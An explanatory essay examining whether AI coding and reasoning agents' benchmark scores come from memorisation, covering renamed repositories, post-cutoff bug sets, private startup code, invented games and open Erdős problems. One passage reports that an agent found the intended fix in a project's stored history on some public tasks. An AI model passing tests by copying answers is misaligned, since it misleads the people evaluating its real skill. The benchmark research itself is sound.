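A researcher could rename every file and function in a copy of Django, leave a known bug in place, and ask an agent to fix it. The program would still behave the same, so any fall in the agent's score should show how much it relied on the familiar names.

The fall in score can overstate or understate the effect of memory. It is too large if losing helpful names makes the task harder even for an agent that has never seen the code. An agent might also recognise the disguised Django from its structure or the libraries it uses, and the fall would then be too small. A good experiment therefore needs a control, such as making the same changes to tasks the model can't have seen.

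### Early tests with puzzles

Researchers first disguised familiar tasks in short problems. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) compared how models did on ordinary tasks and on "counterfactual" versions that change a usual assumption. For example, 27 + 62 is 100 in base 9 instead of 89. The tests covered 11 tasks and models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2, according to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023). The models did substantially worse on the counterfactual versions, though mostly better than chance. GPT-4 usually passed a separate check that it had understood the changed assumption, so misreading the instructions doesn't explain its results. But most people would also make more mistakes in base 9, so the gap doesn't show that the models were only reciting.

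Mystery Blocksworld is closer to a pure disguise. In the original Blocksworld, a model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks on a table. The disguised version replaces the object and action names with misleading words or random strings. *PlanBench* (2022) points out that the two versions are identical to an ordinary planning program, which treats names as arbitrary labels. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reported that GPT-3 and similar models produced fewer successful plans when the problems were disguised.

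In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), the best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of 600 undisguised problems with three to five blocks. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the undisguised problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones and 37.3% of a version with random names. Earlier models had solved only a few percent of the disguised problems and none of those with random names.

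*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) used a similar method for school arithmetic, turning word problems into templates so that researchers could change the names and numbers. Fodor's figures on irrelevant information also come from this paper.

Newer models are much less sensitive to disguise, at least in planning. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks in eight areas, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They then replaced all the names with random strings. The models could not use tools, and a program checked every plan.

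| Model | Solved, original names | Solved, random names | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |

The tasks were new, so the scores can't have fallen because the models lost access to memorised answers. The models must have been using the meanings of the words, or their familiarity with that type of puzzle. Renaming can therefore lower a score even when there is no answer to recall, which matters for the coding experiments below.

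Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the eight types of disguised puzzle from their structure, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban, and never recognised the other four. Disguising the tasks lowered its score by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 for the types it recognised and from 141 to 134 for the others. If recognition were what kept its score up, it should have lost more tasks in the types it didn't recognise. It did, however, use far more reasoning on the disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

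### Disguising a whole code repository

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* applies the idea to SWE-bench Verified. The researchers, most of them at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, began with their recall test, in which people reveal a bug report to the model piece by piece and note any details it produces before they have been revealed.

For every model, more than 65% of the 500 tasks produced clear evidence of leaked material. In more than 18% of the tasks (at least 90), the model recalled something from the patch or the tests. The 18% figure is better evidence that models recalled answers, because the 65% figure also includes cases where the model only named an affected file or function, which it might have inferred from familiarity with the project. Running the same test on bugs reported after the models' release would show how often they guess these names correctly.

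The researchers then built a system called SchrodingerRepo, which changes a task in four ways:

- It rewrites the bug report. One model rewords and reorders the text, another checks that nothing essential is missing, and an engineer reviews the result.
- It renames the project's files, modules, classes and functions. The system splits each name into words and replaces each word consistently. Django's QuerySet, for example, becomes LedgerSuite, and "Query" becomes "Ledger" in other names too. Python's own names and those of outside libraries stay the same.
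- It changes the order of functions and classes within a file, wherever the order doesn't affect how the program runs.
- It rewrites the code around the bug in a different form that behaves the same way, with the bug still in it.

The renaming affects only what the agent sees. When the agent types a command with the new names, the system translates it back and runs it on the original project. For the reordered and rewritten code, the researchers ran the project's tests to confirm that the bug remained and nothing else had broken. They made three disguised versions of each task and averaged the results.

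With all four changes in place, every model solved fewer tasks and took many more actions:

| Model | Original score | Disguised score | Share kept | Average actions, original | Average actions, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 92% | 46 | 100 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 81% | 20 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 76% | 11 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 75% | 51 | 92 |

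The falls range from 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Gemini's was the largest, but the researchers ran it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage, so its result isn't directly comparable with the others.

They also tested each change separately on the other three models. The table gives the effect on the score in percentage points.

| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
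|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded bug report | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| New names | −7.4 | −6.4 | −6.0 |
| Reordered files | −1.6 | −3.4 | −0.8 |
| Rewritten code near the bug | −1.2 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| All four | −8.4 | −11.2 | −6.0 |

Renaming had by far the largest effect. For DeepSeek, it lowered the score as much as all four changes together.

GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek each spent more than 80% of their additional actions in the disguised projects moving through folders, searching, reading files and running small probes, and less than 20% editing and testing. In one Django task, a programmer had written a method called get_FOO_display, and Django kept overwriting it with its own. In the original project, the agent searched for that name pattern, found the responsible file almost at once and finished in 37 actions. In the disguised project, it had to list folders, search both the source and test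 files, and build a small example to confirm that it had found the right code. It submitted the same fix after 217 actions.

The change also made agents slightly worse at answering questions about code. On 144 questions about three other projects, GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.4 to 65.7 out of 100. DeepSeek's fell by only about half a point, but it took 43% more actions. DeepSeek also kept the largest share of its score on SWE-bench Verified, so exploring more may partly make up for unfamiliar names.

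### Whether the disguise makes the tasks harder

Some of the new names could mislead anyone. "Ledger", for instance, suggests accounting to someone looking for database code. To check whether the changes made tasks harder in general, the researchers applied them to 110 tasks from SWE-rebench, a regularly updated collection of GitHub issues. All 110 came after GPT-5.4-mini's release.

GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.27% of these tasks whether the code was original or disguised. On SWE-bench Verified, the same changes had lowered its score from 46.8% to 35.6%. The researchers conclude that the disguise removes familiar cues without making the tasks harder.

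The control is a good idea, but it is too small to settle the question. A score of 17.27% on 110 tasks means the model solved only 19. On SWE-bench Verified, the model lost 24% of its successes. The same proportional loss on the control would be about 4.5 tasks, so a score of 14 or 15 out of 110 would have matched that fall.

Ordinary variation between runs could hide a loss of that size. If chance alone changed the result on ten tasks between two runs, the totals would typically differ by about three tasks (the square root of ten). GPT-5.4-mini also failed more than four fifths of the new tasks. Those it solved were presumably the easiest, and may have been easy enough to solve however they were disguised. The researchers ran this control on only one model, and a small one, so the result tells us little about the other models.

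The number of actions is somewhat better evidence, because it comes from all 110 tasks rather than only the 19 successes. The disguise increased GPT-5.4-mini's actions by 8% on the new tasks and by 76% on SWE-bench Verified. If unfamiliar names caused equal trouble everywhere, the two increases should have been closer. The researchers also report that the extra effort was greater in old, widely used projects, which are more likely to be in the models' training data. However, those projects may also be larger, and names are more useful for searching large projects.

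In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked 50 computer science students to predict the output of short functions, some with renamed variables. The students were right 40.5% of the time with the original names, 1.8 percentage points less often with uninformative names and 2.4 points less often with misleading ones. Each version received about 120 answers, so these differences amount to only two or three answers, and renaming may not have affected accuracy at all. But it did slow the students down by about a minute, from an average of 140 seconds on the original code.

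Some of the agents' extra actions could therefore come from the normal difficulty of reading code with unhelpful names. The students' functions had fewer than 15 lines before the changes, so the experiment doesn't measure how much longer a person would need in a project the size of Django.

Models seem to lose more accuracy than people do on this kind of problem. In *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025), renaming lowered models' accuracy at predicting a program's output from 85.7% to 76.1% on one set of programs, and from 85.4% to 71.2% on solutions to programming contests. The contest result is more surprising because variable names in those programs are typically about two characters long, so they tell a reader little about what the code does. Le and colleagues conclude that names act as cues that help a model retrieve memorised patterns.

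The comparison with the students is rough, because the programs differed and some of Le and colleagues' new names were deliberately misleading or nearly impossible to tell apart. The models, such as GPT-4o, were also older. And an agent would seldom need to predict a short program's output, because it could run the program.

### What the agents seem to remember

The SchrodingerRepo results are more consistent with agents being familiar with the projects than with agents recalling the fixes. Most of the drop in performance came from changing names, and most of the extra work went into finding the right code. If agents had been recalling fixes, disguising the code would also have forced them to work those fixes out, so we would expect more of the extra effort to go into editing and testing. In the Django example, the agent still made the same fix once it found the right code.

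Rewording the bug report had little or no effect. This is also weak evidence against answer recall, because an agent relying on a fix it remembered from training might not have recognised the report in new wording. The evidence is weak because a model can recognise a paraphrase.

Remembering the answers could still account for part of the fall in scores, because a remembered patch is harder to use when its file and function names no longer match the project. The models recalled details of the patch or tests for at least 18% of the tasks, and these may include some of the tasks they solved only before the disguise. The researchers could check this by comparing tasks where a model recalled the patch with tasks where it did not. If the disguise lowered scores equally in both groups, recall would be an unlikely cause.

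Whichever kind of memory is responsible for the drop, the four models kept between 75% and 92% of their original scores. An agent that could only repeat memorised fixes under their original names would have lost far more.

We can't attribute all the remaining performance to general skill, though. The disguised projects still have the same structure and use the same outside libraries, so a model might recognise Django as Gemini recognised Sokoban. An agent might also apply a narrow repair pattern that works whatever the functions are called. We also can't infer much about the strongest agents from these figures. Three of the four models are smaller, cheaper versions, and in Corrêa and colleagues' planning tests the strongest model lost the smallest share of its score.

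### Other attempts to disguise agents' tasks

Rewording alone had little effect in an earlier experiment too. *MLE-bench* (2024) tests agents on 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The researchers rewrote every description to remove the competition's name and other signs of its origin, and an agent based on GPT-4o did about as well as before. The agent scored only 8.4% on the rewritten tasks, so memorised solutions can't have helped it much on the originals.

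Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) found in *Capture the Flags* that renaming hardly mattered even in code. Agents had to exploit a weakness in a program to recover secret text, called the flag. They took 16 small Python challenges from public collections, made 23 altered versions of each, and tested 13 model configurations.

| Code the agent received | Solved, original names | Solved, new names |
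|---|---|---|
| Otherwise unchanged | 98.0% | 97.3% |
| With useless loops added | 88.5% | 81.2% |
| With useless loops, conditions, functions and comments added | 64.0% | 55.7% |

Honarvar and colleagues conclude that models are highly robust to renaming. But they chose challenges that models could already solve reliably, so the agents had spare ability to cope with the renaming. Renaming lowered scores by less than one point on the plain programs, but by seven or eight once the researchers had added useless code. Names may matter much more when an agent has to decide which code to ignore than when it can read the whole program.

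That would explain why renaming had a larger effect on SWE-bench Verified, where the average project has thousands of files, and the explanation doesn't require memorisation. In Honarvar and colleagues' experiment, the altered code mostly made the work take longer. Almost 98% of the failures came from agents using up their allowance of 200,000 tokens, and only about 1% from submitting wrong answers.

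These results also suggest that the agents had not simply memorised the flags. The changes don't affect what a program does, so the flag stays the same, and an agent that remembered it could have submitted it however scrambled the code was. But when the researchers used a tool that encrypts the text in a program and compresses its code, agents solved only 28.4% of the challenges, including some where they just had to run the program.

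A larger fall in score doesn't necessarily mean more memorisation. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) altered SWE-bench Verified in three ways that keep the program working but hide its structure. It routed each import through a chain of four extra layers, renamed the file that needed fixing and surrounded it with near-copies, and moved fixed values into separate files. The average score of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the number of files they opened rose from about 5 to 13.

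This 17-point fall is bigger than any in the SchrodingerRepo study, but the changes would also make the task harder for a programmer with no memory of the project, who would have to follow the chains and rule out the near-copies. Li and colleagues present their changes as a test of whether agents can piece together information from many files. In a related task, agents had to restore a missing link in one of the chains. A short description of how the project had been rearranged raised GPT-5's success rate from 11% to 82%, so the model's main difficulty was working out the new layout.

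In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 solved 65.0% of the original tasks, but the newer GPT-5.1 solved only 44.6% in the SchrodingerRepo study with the same simple harness. The two teams probably used different settings, perhaps for reasoning effort. If GPT-5.1 ran at low reasoning effort, a higher setting might have let it keep more of its score on the disguised tasks.

The clearest evidence of narrow pattern matching comes from agents whose training data researchers know. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on recordings of a stronger model completing tasks. They kept the tasks the same but replaced the names of the agents' commands with synonyms or meaningless symbols. Each command kept its full description, so an agent could still read what the command did.

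On a simulated shopping website, a trained model called AgentLM-14B scored 61.2 with the original commands and less than 5 with either set of new ones. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, went from 46 to more than 50. Agents that failed sometimes kept trying to use the old commands although the instructions listed the new ones. Models without this training mostly handled the new commands well, but GPT-5-mini's score fell from 36.2 to 1.25 on the shopping website when the new names were symbols.

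Gu and colleagues also trained some newer models themselves and compared each one before and after training. In a simulated household, training raised Qwen3-14B's score from 50.5 to 55 with the original commands. With the new names, the trained model scored 44 and 36, while the untrained one scored 49 and 45. Testing only the original commands would have missed that training made the agent worse at household tasks when the names changed. In many of the other environments, trained models still did better than untrained ones after the renaming, so part of what they had learned carried over.

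## How agents do on tasks they cannot have seen

A disguised task is still an old task, and a model may recognise it. Researchers can avoid that problem by testing agents on tasks that cannot have been in the model's training data. They can collect tasks that appeared after the model's training, use code that a company has kept private, or invent an environment from scratch. All three designs prevent answer recall, but each leaves other influences on the score:

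| Kind of task | What the model cannot have seen | What could still affect its score |
|---|---|---|
| Newer than the model | The answer | Familiarity with the project, and differences in difficulty between old and new tasks |
| From private code | The answer and the project | Company code that is harder to work with than open-source code |
| In an invented environment | The answer and the rules | Tasks that are unlike ordinary work |

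Whichever design researchers use, the developer may have trained the model on thousands of similar tasks.

Old and new problems are easiest to match in difficulty when they are short. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested models on GSM8k, a well-known set of school arithmetic problems, and on GSM1k, a new set written to match it, using the same prompt for both. The largest gap was 8 percentage points, for Yi-6B-Chat, a small model that solved 43.7% of the old problems and 35.7% of the new ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 75.2% to 69.0%. Even the models with the largest gaps kept more than four fifths of their scores.

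Researchers can fairly easily write a new arithmetic problem that takes the same steps as an old one. No one can match a bug in a project with thousands of files that closely, so tests of agents have to use new tasks that only roughly match the old ones.

### Tasks newer than the model

In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) automated the method behind SWE-bench to keep collecting new tasks. They started with about 450,000 pull requests. They used a language model to work out how to install each project and a program to check that the human fix made the failing tests pass. This produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 Python projects. For the benchmark, they selected 294 tasks and ran every model five times in the same simple harness.

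They compared results on tasks from January 2025 with results on tasks from March and April. Some of the models were released after 1 March, so they could have seen the January tasks in training. The others were released before January and could not have seen either set, so their scores help check whether one set is harder than the other.

The four older models solved an average of about 9.6% of the January tasks and 11.4% of the later ones, so the later tasks seem to have been slightly easier. If so, the newer models should also have scored about 2 points higher on the later tasks, but they averaged 13.8% on both sets. Exposure to the January tasks might explain this shortfall, but so might chance, because there were only four older models and their results varied. A model's training data usually end some months before its release, so some of the newer models may not have seen the January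 tasks.

DeepSeek released two versions of its V3 model, which allows a closer comparison:

| Tasks | December 2024 version | March 2025 version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 35.2% | 39.7% | +4.5 points |
| January 2025 | 19.1% | 21.7% | +2.6 points |
| March and April 2025 | 21.9% | 21.3% | −0.6 points |

The newer version did better on the old public tasks but no better on the newest ones. We would expect this if DeepSeek's update had added knowledge of particular tasks, or practice that helped mainly on tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified. But the differences on the two newer sets are small compared with the variation between runs.

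Both versions also did much worse on the newer tasks than on SWE-bench Verified. So did the other five models in that comparison, although Qwen2.5-72B fell only from 11.3% to 9.3%. Badertdinov and colleagues conclude that contamination may have inflated some models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. However, developers had screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests, while SWE-rebench relied on a language model that agreed with human ratings of the tests only 67% of the time. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some SWE-rebench tasks may be impossible to solve from the description, which would lower every model's score on that set.

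*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) introduced SWE-bench-Live, another collection that adds new tasks automatically. Agents also did much worse on its fresh tasks than on older, fixed sets, especially when a fix involved several files or a large project. The paper takes this as a sign of how well models generalise, but harder tasks would have produced the same result.

Scores can also rise on newer tasks. According to AI-Radar (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.7% of SWE-rebench's tasks from January 2026. On the SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard for February's tasks, it solved 65.3%. Kimi K2 Thinking rose by the same 13.6 points, from 43.8% to 57.4%. The models were the same, but SWE-rebench's maintainers had removed an 80-step limit and, for some tasks, had started telling agents the names of functions that the tests would call. The new tasks may also have been easier. Changes like these could also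 lower scores, so a fall on newer tasks would not by itself show memorisation.

The level of these scores is more informative than the monthly changes. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and it solved 64.4% of the tasks from February 2026, whose fixes did not exist when OpenAI trained it. Morph (2026), a company that sells tools for coding agents, lists OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified as 80.0%. Even if memorised answers explained all of the 15.6-point difference, which is unlikely because the harnesses and tasks also differ, GPT-5.2 could still have reached about four fifths of its SWE-bench Verified score without them.

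As on ShellBench, agents' results on these new tasks varied between attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 40 of the 57 tasks at least once in five attempts, and 34 every time. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 42 at least once but only 24 every time.

### Private company code

A new bug in a popular project can still be in familiar code. To remove that advantage as well, Scale AI bought private code from startups. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, used it for part of a benchmark with 1,865 tasks in three sets:

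- a public set of 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects
- a held-out set of 858 tasks from 12 other open-source projects, which they keep private
- a commercial set of 276 tasks from 18 startups' private projects

The tasks are larger than those in SWE-bench. The average fix changes 107 lines across about four files, and Deng and colleagues excluded fixes of ten lines or fewer. People rewrote each task description and added a list of requirements and the names of any functions the tests expect.

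For the two open-source sets, the benchmark's designers chose projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. They expected AI companies to leave such code out of their training data for legal reasons. But a licence can't stop a company from training on public code, and OpenAI's audit found some signs of recall on the public set. The commercial set gives much stronger protection because its code was never on the public internet.

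The table compares each model's scores on the public and commercial sets. The 2025 scores come from Deng and colleagues' runs, which had a 50-step limit. The 2026 public scores come from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard page, and the 2026 commercial scores come from Morph's copy of Scale's results. All four 2026 models ran in a newer harness, mini-swe-agent, on both sets.

| Model | Year | Public | Commercial | Share kept |
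|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 2025 | 25.9% | 15.7% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 2025 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 75% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 2026 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 73% |
| Muse Spark | 2026 | 55.0% | 44.7% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 91% |

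Comparing runs with different step limits can make these falls look far larger. With a 50-step limit, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% on the public set and 9.1% on the commercial set, a fall of 8.5 points. Morph compares the 9.1% with a public-set score of 42.7% from a run that allowed 250 steps, which makes the fall look like 33.6 points.

Every model in the table did worse on private code, but the reason is unclear. Deng and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the difficulty of navigating a company's code. Agents that saw the open-source projects in training would also do better on those projects. Copying may have raised some of the public scores too. Morph cites a user's report that Claude Opus 4.6 found the fix in the project's stored history in 21 of 100 public tasks. The commercial set is also small, so Opus 4.6's score on it has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. That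 is more than the model's 4.8-point drop, but GPT-5.4's 15.7-point drop is too large to be chance alone.

Even if all four drops occurred only because the agents could not recall the private code and were unfamiliar with it, an agent would score at most about a quarter lower on private code than on public code. The true effect of memory is probably smaller, unless the startups' tasks were easier than the public ones.

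The held-out set is similar to the public set and no one outside Scale has access to it, so it could show whether developers have trained models on the published tasks. It can't show whether models have memorised open-source fixes in general, because the fixes for both sets have been on the internet.

### How much of the progress carries over

The best published score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in about eight months, but the test conditions also changed. GPT-5 earned the first score at medium reasoning effort, with at most 50 steps and $2 per task. Wombatech identifies the second as Claude Fable 5's score in Anthropic's own harness. Looser limits make a large difference. At high effort, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with the strict limits and 41.8% in a later run with much looser ones.

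A developer's harness may still be a fair test of its model. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the organisation reproduced OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's agent, Codex. Outsiders can therefore obtain the same figure, but comparing it with a score from a simpler harness would exaggerate the model's progress.

Scale's own runs allow a better comparison. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the best score on the public set rose 35.6 points, from 25.9% to 61.5%. On the commercial set, which uses code the models had never seen, it rose 33.7 points, from 17.8% to 51.5%. Scale loosened its limits and changed its harness during that time, so the gains are not all due to better models. But if they had come mainly from memorising open-source fixes, the public score should have risen much more than the commercial one, and it rose only 1.9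 points more.

Developers have since reported higher scores on the public tasks, including 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Morph. About a quarter of those tasks have tests that can reject good work, so we need to know how the agent passed them before treating 89.9% as a measure of skill. A score for the same model on the commercial set would help, but Morph doesn't list one.

### Games with unknown rules

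Even when a test uses private code, models have trained on a great deal of other code. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark goes further by putting an agent in a small computer game that its designers invented for the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim as creating environments that are easy for people and hard for AI.

The agent sees a grid of coloured cells and can take a few actions, but no one tells it the rules or how to win. In a game called ls20, the player moves around a map and has to transform a symbol until it matches the one at the exit. The agent must find this out by acting and watching what changes. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes six games from an early version of ARC-AGI-3, each with eight to ten levels. Every level adds a new rule, so an agent can't win the game by repeating what worked on the first level.

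*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people need, because an agent with unlimited moves might finish some levels by trying everything. An agent that completes a level with far more actions than people need gets little credit for it, so an agent that scores 1% may have completed more than 1% of the levels.

When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.50%. It had almost no success at working out the rules of unfamiliar games as efficiently as a person, though it had solved 65.3% of SWE-rebench's tasks from February, which involved fixing recent bugs. Both sets of tasks were new to it, so the results are some of the best evidence that a model's skill can depend heavily on the kind of task, even when it has no answers to recall. But the games differ from coding in many ways, including the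 need to interpret a changing picture, so the low score doesn't show which ability the model lacked.

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, uses its Standard harness to compare models from different companies, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* instead reports 99.9% and calls the benchmark saturated. ARC Prize measured that score too, but on a second harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context over a long run.

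ARC Prize published both results on the same day, so the 37-point difference does not show improvement over time. The like-for-like comparison is the rise from 0.50% to 62.7%. The higher score shows what Astra can do with better software around it, which is useful to someone choosing a product.

An improvement this fast has two plausible explanations. Models may have become much better at exploring unfamiliar situations, or their developers may have trained them on many similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that earlier ARC benchmarks, though carefully designed, became vulnerable to overfitting as training data began to target them. A developer could study the public games, generate thousands more in the same style and train a model to play them. The private games would still be new to the model, but it would have learned what such games tend to involve.

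That practice might also produce useful general habits, such as trying each action once and recording what it does. People who have played many video games learn new ones faster, and we don't usually call this memorisation. To find out how general the habits are, researchers would have to test the same model in unfamiliar settings that don't resemble the ARC games.

### Problems no one had solved

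Unsolved mathematical problems guard unusually well against answer recall, because no correct answer exists to memorise. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 of them that were still open in August 2026, chosen for their difficulty and mathematical interest.

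An agent must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, with a $300 budget and up to 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems in the official run. It disproved one with a counterexample and proved the other. The solutions cost $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

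The low scores are not evidence that models mostly memorise, since human mathematicians had also failed to solve these problems. Writing a proof in Lean also adds a lot of work. When an OpenAI model resolved a different Erdős problem, its ordinary proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines of code. An agent could find the right argument and run out of money before it finished writing the proof in Lean.

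Epoch AI also made extra attempts with larger budgets and different setups. Across all the attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once. It solved two of them every time (in six attempts at one and four at the other), but it solved another in only two of four attempts and the remaining two in only one of three attempts each.

A problem can seem unsolved when someone has already published the answer. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found existing papers that Bloom did not know about. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". The same mistake is possible in the new set, but less likely for difficult problems of wide interest than for obscure ones. Mathematicians can also check whether Astra's proofs closely resemble earlier work.

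This protection weakens as people and AI systems solve the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a large release of proofs by OpenAI. Later models may train on those solutions, so Epoch AI can exclude the affected problems and compare all models on the rest. None of the models it had tested by then had a published training cutoff later than June 2026, and all the solutions appeared after that.

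Solving an open problem rules out recall of a complete answer, but the model may still have learned many of the methods it used from other proofs, as mathematicians do. The result also can't show whether the skill extends beyond mathematics. Developers can train models on huge numbers of mathematical problems, and the agent can use Lean to find exactly where a proof fails. A client who wants a bathroom redesigned can't give such exact feedback, so Astra's proofs are weak evidence of how it would do on the Remote Labor Index.

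### The critics' reply

Answer recall can't explain most of what agents achieve on new bugs and private code. It may still add some points to their scores on old public tasks. Familiarity is harder to dismiss, because most new coding tasks come from public projects. The four 2026 models lost between 5 and 16 points on private code, and the four models in the SchrodingerRepo study lost between 6 and 14 when their tasks were in disguised projects. The two methods have different weaknesses, so the similar results make it more plausible that familiarity has an effect of up to this size. (GPT-5.4-mini lost nothing when researchers disguised new tasks, but that control was small.)

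These tests are much weaker evidence against narrow pattern matching than against memorisation. An agent that has never seen a particular bug may have trained on thousands like it. Badertdinov and colleagues built SWE-rebench for training as well as testing, and they offer its 21,336 tasks as training material. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes a way to learn from past fixes and generate new tasks from them, so that training isn't limited by the supply of real bugs. A model trained on such tasks could do well on next month's bugs without being able to handle a different kind of work.

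In Fodor's example, BERT did much better on new problems generated the same way as its training problems than on other problems. By the same reasoning, heavy training can look like general skill on any benchmark that resembles the training tasks.

This reply is a good objection to treating a high score on new tasks as proof of general reasoning, but it is not the same as saying that models recall answers. A company that wants ordinary bugs fixed in its private code may not care whether the agent's skill extends to unfamiliar games. Muse Spark 1.1's 51.5% on the commercial set is relevant to that company whether the skill is broad or came from practising on similar bugs. The company should be more cautious about giving the agent tasks unlike the ones developers train on.

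The reply is also testable only if critics say in advance which tasks are too different from the training examples for practice to help. Otherwise they could explain away every success, because almost any new task resembles something in a large training set. A critic might predict, for example, that a model that does well on ARC-AGI-3 will score close to zero on the next invented environment until its developer can train for it.

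The score on the first day of a new benchmark is useful for this reason, but ARC-AGI-3's first score was low partly because its designers chose tasks that were hard for AI. For a fairer test, designers would choose new environments for their variety and test them on people, without first checking how models did. If leading models did nearly as well there as in familiar environments, narrow practice would be a poor explanation for their scores.
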